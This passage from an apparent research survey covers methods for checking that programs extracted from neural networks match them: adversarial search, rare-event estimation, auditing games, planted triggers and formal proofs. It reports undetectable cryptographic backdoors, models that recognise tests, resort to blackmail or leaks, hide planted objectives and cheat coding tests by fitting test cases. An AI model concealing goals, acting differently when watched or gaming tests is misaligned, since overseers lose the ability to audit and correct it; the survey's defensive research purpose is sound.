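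A method can find counterexamples without producing a faithful program. After 400 seconds, the best automaton for the email network had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues report that this happens whenever a network has failed to learn the intended language properly. The method finds errors quickly, and then the automaton grows until time runs out.

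Experiments by Khmelnitsky and colleagues showed that a clever search does not always beat random testing. The errors in those experiments were probably common enough for random strings to hit them, in which case a search only adds overhead.

The method relies on the single running state of a recurrent network, which a transformer doesn't have. But we can apply the same idea to a transformer by extracting two programs from it in different ways, looking for inputs on which they disagree, and running the transformer on those inputs. Short programs are quick to run, and an automatic checker may be able to compare them, so this could find disagreements between a program and the transformer with little compute. It would miss any mechanism that both programs leave out.

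### Finding the largest difference

Instead of looking for any disagreement, we can look for the biggest. In 2022, Wei, Nair and colleagues, in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed assessing a model f by comparing it with a reference model f₀ that people already regard as safe. They calculate the maximum deviation,

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C,

where D here is a measure of how far apart two outputs are. C is a certification set, which contains every input that the model might conceivably meet, however unlikely. A human body temperature of 27°C belongs in C because it is possible, even if no patient in the data had it. For an extracted program, the network would be f and the program f₀.

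Wei and colleagues recommend measuring the deviation on numerical scores, such as probabilities, instead of final labels. Scores show how close two models are to disagreeing even when their labels match, so a search can move towards inputs where the gap is growing.

If both models are decision trees, we can calculate the maximum difference between them exactly. Each tree divides the inputs into regions and gives one output per region, so we only need to compare overlapping regions. Two trees the size of VIPER's Pong tree, with 31 nodes and 16 final regions each, would need at most 256 comparisons. A similar shortcut works for models that add up a separate contribution from each input variable. For neural networks, Wei and colleagues offer only general-purpose search, which may miss the maximum, and leave better methods to future work. A reviewer can therefore calculate exactly how far two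 extracted trees differ, but not yet how far either differs from the network.

They treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, and they are as interested in the inputs that cause it as in its size, because one model may have learned a useful pattern that the other lacks. In the transfer argument, a deviation rules out worst-case agreement on C, but it doesn't show that the network is unsafe, because the network's output may be harmless or even better than the program's. A reviewer who finds a deviation should work out what the network is doing on those inputs and whether the program has left out a mechanism that could matter elsewhere.

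The size of a deviation is also a poor measure of how serious it is. Replacing one polite greeting with another may produce a huge KL divergence, while a small change in a medication dose could be fatal. It makes sense to examine several of the largest deviations, along with smaller ones that change something important.

### Estimating events too rare to observe

Random testing needs billions of runs to measure a disagreement rate of one in a billion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods meant to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs, using transformers with one, two and four layers. For eight kinds of random input, they ran each network on about 4.3 billion samples to find out how often particular tokens ranked highest in its output. They kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in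 100,000, and then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the network.

One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and we find an altered distribution under which it happens in one sample out of ten and every input that causes it is 100,000 times as likely. We count each occurrence as 1/100,000, so the average is 1/10 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. Ten samples with one occurrence already give a rough estimate.

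The other approach fits a distribution to activity inside the network and extrapolates it to events nobody has seen. The best version Wu and Hilton tried splits the activity just before the output into two parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones.

Both approaches beat ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is hopeless, but we can easily estimate that hash's probability by treating all hashes as equally likely. Wu and Hilton hope methods based on a network's internals will eventually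 handle such cases.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same networks and inputs in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, but got less favourable results for importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. In the earlier comparison, Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities, which concealed these zeros and would not be possible in real use, where the true probabilities are unknown. The extrapolation method never returned zero in this way, but it overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens.

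Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If one case in ten passes the first level, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for six levels, the event has a probability of one in a million. The method takes these steps in the network's internal activity instead of its inputs. Its estimates were less biased than those of the extrapolation method, but their errors varied more from token to token. The extrapolation method is better when underestimating is much worse than overestimating, because it tends to overestimate. A safety reviewer would usually prefer that tendency, and the most dangerous result is an estimate of zero from a failed search.

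These experiments estimate how often a network outputs a certain token, not how often it disagrees with a program. Importance sampling should carry over, because a computer can also check whether the program and the network give different outputs. Wu and Hilton suggest detecting a deceptive model by estimating how often it would do something catastrophic across a very wide range of inputs, but this requires a formal definition of catastrophe. Measuring disagreement with a program needs no such definition, although it also counts harmless differences. Extrapolation would be harder to adapt, because it would have to model the program's behavior as well.

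The experiments also differ greatly from real use. Wu and Hilton drew every input token independently, so most inputs weren't meaningful text. They looked at a single output token, but harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens.

Angell and colleagues studied complete answers from larger language models. For a fixed query, they estimated how often the model's random choice of words would lead to a harmful answer. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully on 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose the most likely token. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling, using a version of the model altered to be less safe, gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. If the deployed network draws its words at random, running it once on each test input can miss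 disagreements that are rare among the possible answers, even when the question is common.

Another way to use fewer samples is to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour and projecting how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The study doesn't cover deployments where the queries differ in kind from the test queries. The forecast also depends on the rarest queries following the same trend as the less rare ones. A dormant trigger need not follow any trend, because the network's behaviour on other inputs may show no sign of it.

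None of these estimates has the guarantee that makes the rule of three useful. Under that rule, three million samples with no disagreements bound the disagreement rate regardless of the network's internals. The accuracy of an estimate from 65,536 runs depends on assumptions about where the rare events are, and researchers have checked those assumptions only where it was practical to find the true answer by brute force.

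### Differences that no efficient search can find

For some networks, no practical amount of testing or searching will find the rare disagreements. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone who trains a classifier for others could plant a backdoor in it using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The network behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient method can do. If they are right, nobody who can only run the network can tell it from one without a backdoor.

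An extracted program could therefore match the network on every input a reviewer will ever try, while the holder of the backdoor key can still make the two differ at will. Inspecting the network may not help either, because certain training methods allow a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the network's parameters and all its training data.

This result concerns a malicious developer, and it doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces anything similar. A model that became deceptive during training might have a much cruder trigger, which a search could find. But testing and searching aren't guaranteed to find every hidden difference, so a claim that none exists needs stronger support if it has to cover deliberate sabotage, such as a proof over the whole domain.

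Even a backdoor of this kind is useless to an attacker if the program runs without the network, or if the system withholds every output on which the program and the network disagree.

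## Testing agreement on the inputs that matter for safety

On most random test inputs, a disagreement between the program and the network would do no harm. A reviewer could instead require high fidelity only on safety-relevant inputs. This can greatly reduce the overall fidelity required, but only if someone can identify those inputs in advance.

### What an average hides

Let R be the set of safety-relevant inputs, r the share of D that falls in R, and δ_R the disagreement rate within R. The overall disagreement rate δ is a weighted average:

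δ = r · δ_R + (1 − r) · (disagreement rate outside R).

The second term can't be negative, so

δ_R ≤ δ / r,

up to a maximum of 100%. The two sides are equal when every disagreement falls in R. We can call this the dilution bound, because agreement on ordinary inputs dilutes disagreement on the important ones.

If δ and r are both 0.1%, the bound is 100%, so a program with a match accuracy of 99.9% may disagree with the network on every safety-relevant input. To guarantee a disagreement rate of at most 1% within R, we would need δ to be at most 0.01 × 0.1% = 0.001%, which is a match accuracy of at least 99.999%.

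Drawing test inputs directly from R requires far fewer of them. By the rule of three, 300 inputs from R with no disagreement show that δ_R is at most about 1%. Showing that δ is at most 0.001% takes 300,000 inputs from D, of which only about 300 would fall in R.

### How much fidelity the restriction saves

If we apply the earlier bound on bad outputs only within R and count the network's bad outputs elsewhere separately, we get

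Pr(M bad) ≤ Pr(P bad) + r · δ_R + Pr(M bad outside R).

If R contains every input on which the network could give a bad output, the last term is zero and disagreements outside R don't matter. The earlier claim of fewer than 1 bad output in 10,000, based on a program that gives a bad output on 1 input in 40,000, needed a match accuracy above 99.9925% across all inputs. If R makes up 0.1% of D, a match accuracy above 92.5% within R is enough.

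That figure should worry a reviewer, because the network could still fail on one in 13 of the inputs where failure is dangerous. The claim holds only because such inputs are rare. For serious harms, it is better to state the claim within R, for example "fewer than 1 bad output in 10,000 safety-relevant inputs". Then δ_R has to be as low as δ had to be before, and the restriction mostly saves testing effort.

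The last term of the bound is harder to deal with, because no test within R can measure it.

### Building the set

Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works back to the inputs that could lead to it. For an assistant that answers nurses' questions about medicines, one harm is an overdose. The outputs that could cause it include a dose that is too high and a missing warning. The inputs that could lead to those outputs include questions about children, kidney disease and unit conversions. The resulting list can miss inputs that lead to harm in ways the analysts don't know about.

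Reviewers can then test more of these high-stakes situations than a random sample from D would contain, and weight the results to estimate the overall rate. Suppose R is 0.1% of D, and reviewers test 1,000 inputs from R and 1,000 from elsewhere in D. If they find 20 disagreements in R and 5 outside it, the estimate of δ_R is 2%, and the estimate of δ is 0.001 × 2% + 0.999 × 0.5%, or about 0.5%. A random sample of 2,000 inputs from D would have contained about two from R.

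Reviewers can also test the program on inputs where the network makes mistakes, and on inputs from distributions other than the one used for extraction. They can choose both kinds without having to imagine a particular harm. Whatever kind they choose, they should withhold some of the inputs from the people who extract the program, because a program fitted to those inputs will probably agree with the network on them.

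### Inputs on which the network errs

A program can reproduce a network's correct answers and still misrepresent how the network fails. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in circuits by scoring them separately on prompts the network gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the network is wrong, a circuit agrees with it only if it gives the same wrong answer.

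In their "John gave a drink to" task, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong one of two names on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table shows how often each of four circuits made the same choice as the network when everything outside the circuit had its average activity. The last column combines the previous two, using the network's error rate.

| Circuit | Size | Network right | Network wrong | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
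| Built by hand | 26 attention heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC (removes connections one at a time) | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG (ranks connections by estimated effect) | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning (trains a switch for each connection) | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |

The hand-built circuit matched the network on almost 99% of prompts but failed to reproduce 85% of the network's mistakes. The network got roughly four in five of the prompts behind the circuit's mistakes right, so studying those prompts would mostly not show how the network fails. Edge Pruning did worst on the network's mistakes. It is also the closest of the four to the pruning step of Huang and colleagues, which also trains switches.

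The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain the gap. With Google's Gemma-2 model on a set of hard science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were mistakes, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. On the names task, Zhang and colleagues tried giving mistakes half the total weight in ACDC's search. Agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Weighting an extraction towards the important inputs may therefore improve fidelity on those inputs and reduce it on others.

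Part of the gap arises because a network's mistakes are often close calls, where any small change can alter the answer. When the researchers compared mistakes with right answers that were equally close, the gap shrank in several of the science-question experiments and sometimes reversed, but it persisted for every circuit on the names task. There were exceptions to the general pattern, such as a circuit for the Python documentation task that reproduced 69% of the mistakes and 66% of the right answers.

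The circuits had left out real mechanisms. Adding 63 selected attention-head outputs to the hand-built circuit raised its agreement with the network on the network's mistakes from 14% to 75% on fresh prompts, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The expanded circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original had missed. When the researchers gave the added heads the information they would have received if the object in the sentence had been a snack, the circuit went back to the right name in 107 of those 137 cases. This fits the earlier finding that the same kind of circuit did worst on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. The object influences which name the network picks, partly through components outside the circuit, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of the object matters.

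The same split would be easy to report for extracted programs that sort or copy, because the right answers are known. The match accuracies that Huang and colleagues measured on random inputs combine the two groups. But passing this test is not enough for a safety argument, because ordinary mistakes are not deception, and an answer that misleads an overseer may look correct to whoever scores the task.

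### Inputs unlike those used for extraction

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified version of a network stays faithful when the inputs change. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second attention layer and compared the simplified networks with the originals on familiar bracket patterns, new patterns and deeper nesting.

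One of the simplifications compressed the information that the layer uses to decide where to attend into a few numbers per position. With as few as four numbers, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified network often differed from it. Someone who had studied only the simplified network would have underestimated what the original could do.

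Another simplification made each position attend only to the position with the highest attention score. It was faithful on both familiar and new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original network. A mismatch in this direction is more worrying for a safety argument because the simplified model succeeds on inputs where the network fails. The result also shows that passing a test on one shifted distribution doesn't guarantee passing on another.

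Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no less faithful on more deeply nested Java. Faithfulness dropped most on predictions that need precise use of the context. Simplifying one attention head that seems to copy earlier words cut agreement on repeated words to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

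The compression seems to keep whatever varies most in the sample used to compute it (1,000 training sequences for the bracket networks) and drop features that are faint there but matter elsewhere. Including unusual inputs might reduce the problem, but a feature can still be faint in a sample that contains it. Pruning a program on random inputs carries a similar risk.

These experiments simplified only one part of a network at a time, and the researchers expect that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps. An extracted program replaces the entire network, so its gaps may be larger still. But a program that captures the network's actual algorithm could carry over to new inputs very well, as Huang and colleagues' best programs do up to length 150. A reviewer can't tell from agreement on familiar inputs whether a program has captured that algorithm.

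### Triggers that nobody can list

The main objection to testing only on safety-relevant inputs is that nobody can list the inputs on which a deceptive network would misbehave. Hazard analysis finds situations where a mistake would be dangerous, but a deceptive network might behave perfectly in all of them and misbehave on an input that looks harmless, such as a document containing a particular date. This is why vojtakovarik demanded an explanation that covers all possible inputs. In the bound above, such misbehaviour counts toward the term Pr(M bad outside R), which the test doesn't measure.

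A network may also recognise when it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several leading developers distinguished tests from real deployment, and used blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their situation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a model that other researchers built in 2025 to study this awareness. A program extracted and checked only on recognisable tests could miss what the network does in real use. High-stakes inputs written by reviewers may be especially easy to recognise as tests, because real emergencies are rare and often messy.

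A network can distinguish a test from real use only by its input, so fidelity tests can avoid detection by replaying exact records of real use. Reviewers can then compare the network's outputs with the program's without labelling either as deceptive. However, old records don't contain opportunities for harm that have yet to arise. Replaying is also difficult for a network that acts in the world, because its actions affect its later inputs.

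### Known-answer tests

The best reply to the objection is to test the extraction method on networks whose secrets somebody already knows. If the method reliably brings planted triggers into the program, we have some reason to trust it on triggers that nobody has listed. A known-answer test of program extraction could work like this:

1. One team trains several networks. It plants a hidden objective or a trigger in some of them and leaves the others clean.
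2. A second team, which doesn't know which networks are clean, extracts a program from each, using the same settings and kinds of input as it would for a real network.
3. The second team reads the programs and reports any deceptive branch.
4. The first team reveals the answers. They count how many programs contained the planted behaviour, how many of those the readers caught, and how often the readers accused a clean network.

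Whether extraction captures a trigger can depend on how often the trigger occurs in the extraction inputs. In the method of Huang and colleagues, pruning is the step most likely to lose it. If the penalty for keeping a connection is 0.001 (an invented figure) and the trigger's mechanism needs ten connections, the total penalty is 0.01. If removing those connections causes a divergence of 20 nats whenever the trigger occurs, pruning should keep them only if the trigger occurs on more than one input in 2,000. Successfully extracting a common trigger is therefore little evidence that the method would capture a rare one.

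There seems to be no published test of program extraction with a planted objective or trigger. The closest work is *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), which describes compiling random RASP programs into transformer weights and training a model on the pairs. Because the correct program is known for every network, such pairs could also be used to check an extraction. But the programs contain no planted objective or trigger, and the weights come from a compiler, whereas Huang and colleagues worked with networks trained in the usual way. A simple first experiment would be to write a program with one rare branch, compile it, and see whether extraction recovers the branch.

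### Blind audits of language models

In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind test of other auditing methods, an "auditing game" in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the game's designers first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias was toward answers that end with a film recommendation. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

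Three of the four teams found the objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools did considerably better than the team without access to the data. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of access to the data.

One game with four teams is a small sample. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, that auditors differ in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is close to impossible. Program extraction should be easier to test repeatedly, because it is mostly automated and new people are needed only to read the extracted program.

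*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an AI agent. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has a second model write many openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that use only its outputs.

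The agent often had the right evidence but failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the given test cases. An internal tool showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Human readers of an extracted program might likewise see a strange branch without understanding its purpose, so the test above counts the branches in the programs separately from those that readers catch.

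### Why planted cases may be easier

Success on planted cases may not carry over to deception that arises in ordinary training. *AuditBench* acknowledges that each of its behaviours was instilled through narrow extra training. Such training changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents, so the result may be easier to find than a behaviour that emerges gradually and spreads through the network. In an extracted program, a planted trigger might appear as a separate branch, while a natural one might be mixed with useful computation.

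Results also depend on how the behaviour was planted. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The researchers don't know which kind of model best resembles a future deceptive one, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

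A method that works on one planted case may fail on a copy of it. In the 2025 game, having the model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour revealed information about the hidden biases in 11.4% of samples. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues recreated the model from a different base model, this rate fell to almost zero after they trained the new model not to confess. They found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited the biases, but they aren't sure it would have led an auditing team to the objective.

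Planted behaviours are also limited to what designers think of and choose to hide. Anthropic has trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, in most cases only when its own staff were using them. The trigger is realistic, but Anthropic did not train the models to make their sabotage hard to detect or to evade the audit, and a model that became deceptive without being trained to might do both.

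Failure is therefore more informative than success. If an extraction method misses simple planted triggers, nobody should rely on it to show that a network has none. If it recovers all of 20 planted triggers, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 14% of triggers planted in the same way. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that a network is deceptive, and the readers find nothing in its program. With a miss rate of 14%, that chance falls to about 1.5%. But if the method missed natural deception about 78% of the time, as often as the *AuditBench* agent missed behaviours in its hardest group, it would fall only to 8%.

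## Proving agreement over a whole set of inputs

A proof can rule out every disagreement between a program and a network over a stated set of inputs, including those too rare for testing to find. So far, researchers have completed such proofs only for very small networks or for networks they rebuilt to make a proof possible.

### How a solver proves agreement

To prove that a program P and a network M agree on a domain X, we give a solver (software that settles logical and arithmetical questions) the task of finding a counterexample:

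Is there an x in X such that M(x) ≠ P(x)?

If the solver finds an input in X on which the network M and the program P disagree, we can run both on it to confirm the disagreement. If it proves that no such input exists, M and P agree on every input in X, but the proof doesn't cover inputs outside X. The solver may also run out of time without settling whether they agree on all of X.

As an invented example, suppose the network computes

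M(x) = ReLU(x) − 1.01 · ReLU(x − 1),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The program returns 0 if x is below 0, 1 if x is above 1, and x itself in between. We ask whether their outputs ever differ by more than 0.05 when x is between −5 and 5. The solver considers three cases:

- If x is below 0, both ReLUs give 0, so the network and the program both return 0.
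- If x is between 0 and 1, only the first ReLU is active, so both return x.
- If x is above 1, the network returns x − 1.01(x − 1) = 1.01 − 0.01x and the program returns 1. The difference is 0.01(x − 1), which is at most 0.04.

This proves that the network and the program agree to within 0.05 on infinitely many inputs. But if the domain extended to 101, the solver would find that the network returns 0 for that input while the program still returns 1.

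Two ReLUs gave three cases, but n ReLUs can give up to 2ⁿ, or about a quadrillion for n = 50. Solvers can skip many cases, but the problem is NP-complete for the most popular networks and properties (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*), so no known method is fast on every instance. The best tools can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, such as whether an image classifier gives the same answer after a small change to a given image. A safety argument usually has to cover a much larger set of inputs than small changes to one image.

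Transformers are harder still because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation, so the formulas are no longer linear within each case. If the domain is small and finite, we can test every input instead, as Lee and colleagues did with 335,922 inputs. But a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, which is too many to test.

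*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies solvers of this kind to circuits in image models. Its algorithms search for circuits that provably agree with the model over a continuous region of inputs. The circuits they found had substantially stronger guarantees than those found by standard methods. Continuous regions suit images because pixel values can change by small amounts, but tokens are discrete, so proofs about text need a different kind of domain.

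### Proofs about circuits, surrogates and rebuilt networks

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried several ways to prove that part of a transformer behaves the same as a short program. One task was to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one.

The most direct way to prove agreement over a whole set of inputs is to translate a circuit into formulas and give them to a solver. Somani did this for a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and proved that a circuit with three connections makes the same choice as the program on all 128 possible inputs. Running the 128 inputs would also have proved this. The solver was more useful for claims about infinitely many cases, such as the claim that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 to each number in the circuit's last internal state.

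The proof shows only that the circuit and the program are equivalent. To apply it to the network, we also need to know that the circuit and the network make the same choice on every input in the domain. The comparison uses only the scores of the two quotation marks, so it would not detect a network that gave some other token a higher score than both.

When a circuit is too complicated to translate, Somani trains a small ReLU network to imitate it. The solver then compares the program with this surrogate. The result applies to the circuit only if the surrogate matches the circuit on every input in the same domain, which requires a separate check.

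One program for tracking quotation marks matched all the examples used to fit or select it, but the solver found a three-symbol counterexample, `!"!`. The program output a double quotation mark, while the circuit and its surrogate output a single quotation mark. The program's answer appears correct, so a reviewer who relied on the program would have missed the circuit's mistake. A program for counting brackets passed the same kind of check over its whole domain.

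Neither approach worked for a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The attention formulas were too complicated for the solver, and simple circuits kept failing on new prompts. One circuit for matching brackets was right on every prompt used to select it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. Somani added those prompts to the data and selected another circuit, which was wrong on 1 of 256 new prompts. A bracket circuit finally got all of 512 new prompts right, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

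Somani therefore rebuilt the network by removing layer normalisation, replacing the attention patterns of two heads with short programs, and adjusting only those heads' weights to restore the right answers. The solver could then prove that a three-connection circuit that includes one of these heads chooses the right quotation mark on each of 1,280 listed prompts. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

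This proof is about a circuit in the rebuilt network. Somani does not claim that the original network contains such a circuit or that its attention works like the program. Huang and colleagues' exact translation into D-RASP likewise matches an altered network, so they had to measure that network's agreement with the original. The rebuilt network can also do the task in a second way that is not in the program. With both program heads switched off, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

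In earlier attempts, Somani retrained the whole network after inserting the programs. The network recovered its performance, but its answers stayed the same when Somani removed the programs. A network therefore won't necessarily depend on a readable program inserted into it.

### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

For a rate claim, it is enough to prove that a network is right on a large share of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A program that returns the largest number is always right, so a network's accuracy is also the rate at which it agrees with that program. The proofs apply to the trained networks themselves and cover all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

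Each network had a single attention head and no other layers. The head attended mainly to the largest number and copied it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, so 40 received far more attention than 30.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the structure of the network. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that the network must be right on the input 12, 40, 7, 30 if it is right on all related inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value. These include 12, 40, 12, 30 and 7, 40, 7, 30. Many inputs depend on the same simpler ones, so there are far fewer to check. Even shorter proofs also use the observation about what the head attends to.

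| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs give lower figures because they use the worst case for everything they don't compute. Suppose two parts of a network contribute y and −y to a score, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for y being 0 in the first part and 10 in the second, so it shows only that the total is at least −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of loss by moving the predictable share of one term into the other before taking the worst cases. That raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

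Causal scrubbing fills in the unexplained parts of a network with activity from other inputs, but these proofs in effect fill them in with the most damaging values possible. An explanation that leaves out something important therefore gets a poor bound. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the bound measures how faithful an explanation is. One group of proofs assumed that attention depends only on the size of the number it goes to, and the bounds were tighter for networks in which this was closer to true. The correlation was moderate. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, how closely the assumption held accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

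In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recommend this approach for comparing explanations because it rewards both a tight bound and a short proof. They add that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

Even for these tiny networks, a proven accuracy of 95.3% allows disagreement with the program on up to 4.7% of inputs, almost 60 times the true rate. By the rule of three, testing 64 random inputs and finding no disagreement would support the same limit with 95% confidence. The proof removes the remaining 5% of doubt, but few reviewers would find that worth the effort at this level of accuracy.

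The main obstacle to better bounds is the way small errors combine. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a simple pattern with only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

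### How errors grow from layer to layer

Suppose we replace each of a network's L layers with readable code. Given the same input, each number the code outputs differs from the layer's by at most ε. Each layer amplifies any difference in its input by at most a factor of k.

After one layer, the difference is at most ε. The next layer can turn this into kε and add an error of its own, which makes kε + ε. After L layers, the difference is at most

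E = ε(1 + k + k² + … + k^(L−1)) = ε(k^L − 1)/(k − 1),

or simply Lε if k is 1.

Suppose the last layer outputs a score for each possible answer, and let m be the margin between the network's top two scores. In the worst case, the top score is E lower in the code and the second score is E higher. The code is therefore certain to give the same answer only if m is greater than 2E. The table shows the results for ten layers, ε = 0.001 and m = 1.

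| Amplification k | Largest error E | 2E | Same answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.23 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.02 | 2.05 | No |
| 3 | 29.5 | 59 | No |

With k = 2, the guarantee holds for up to eight layers, where 2E is 0.51, and fails at nine, where it is 1.02. Extending it to ten layers would require an error below 0.00049 in each layer. When the guarantee fails, the code and the network may still always agree, but this calculation can't prove it.

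*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proves a general version of this bound, in which each layer can have its own ε and k, and uses the proof assistant Lean to check every step. The theorem holds for all inputs if the values of ε and k do. But the values of ε come from certificates that record the largest error seen on a fixed set of prompts. For TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the harder of two sets had ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. Andric states that the certificates guarantee nothing about other inputs.

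Even on the recorded prompts, a certificate allows exceptions. It typically required the error to be below a small limit for 94% of tokens. The extracted blocks (each an attention layer and the layer after it) are copies of the same weights in another format, so they are no easier to read than the originals. *BlockCert* therefore shows how one could record and check evidence about an extraction, but not how closely a simplified program would match the network.

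The amplification factors are a bigger problem. Andric calculated upper limits on k for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks, and they ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If the limit were only 100,000 for every block, an error in the first block could in theory grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁵ by the end.

Actual errors grow far less. In one experiment, Andric weakened part of block 15, which changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final internal state by up to 42. Six blocks came after it, so the change grew by a factor of about 1.5 per block. A proof can't use this figure because it was measured on a small set of prompts, and the growth might be greater on others.

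### Exact programs and inexact networks

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted programs that are provably correct for inputs of any length. They trained small networks to do arithmetic by moving around a grid and reading and writing one symbol at a time. The networks update an internal state at every step, as recurrent networks do, and are not transformers. After training on sums of numbers with at most three digits, the best networks could add 5,000-digit numbers.

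The researchers then extracted a finite-state machine from each trained network. For one type of network, they took the most probable next state and action in every situation. They proved that eight of the extracted machines carry out their tasks exactly. Some add or multiply numbers of any length, and others can run any program for a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) that works on binary inputs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers checked the arguments, and software checked the parts with a finite number of cases.

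These proofs establish line 1 of the transfer argument, that the program has the desired property. Line 2, that the network agrees with the program, needs an argument of its own. The machine is always in a single state, whereas the network's internal state is a mixture that gives a little weight to others. Suppose that the mixture is never further than ε from the machine's state, that rounding changes each score by at most ρ, and that the right action leads every other by at least μ when the state is pure. The network then always takes the same action as the machine if

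μ > ε + 2ρ.

The mixture can reduce the lead by ε. Rounding can reduce it by 2ρ, because it affects both of the scores we are comparing.

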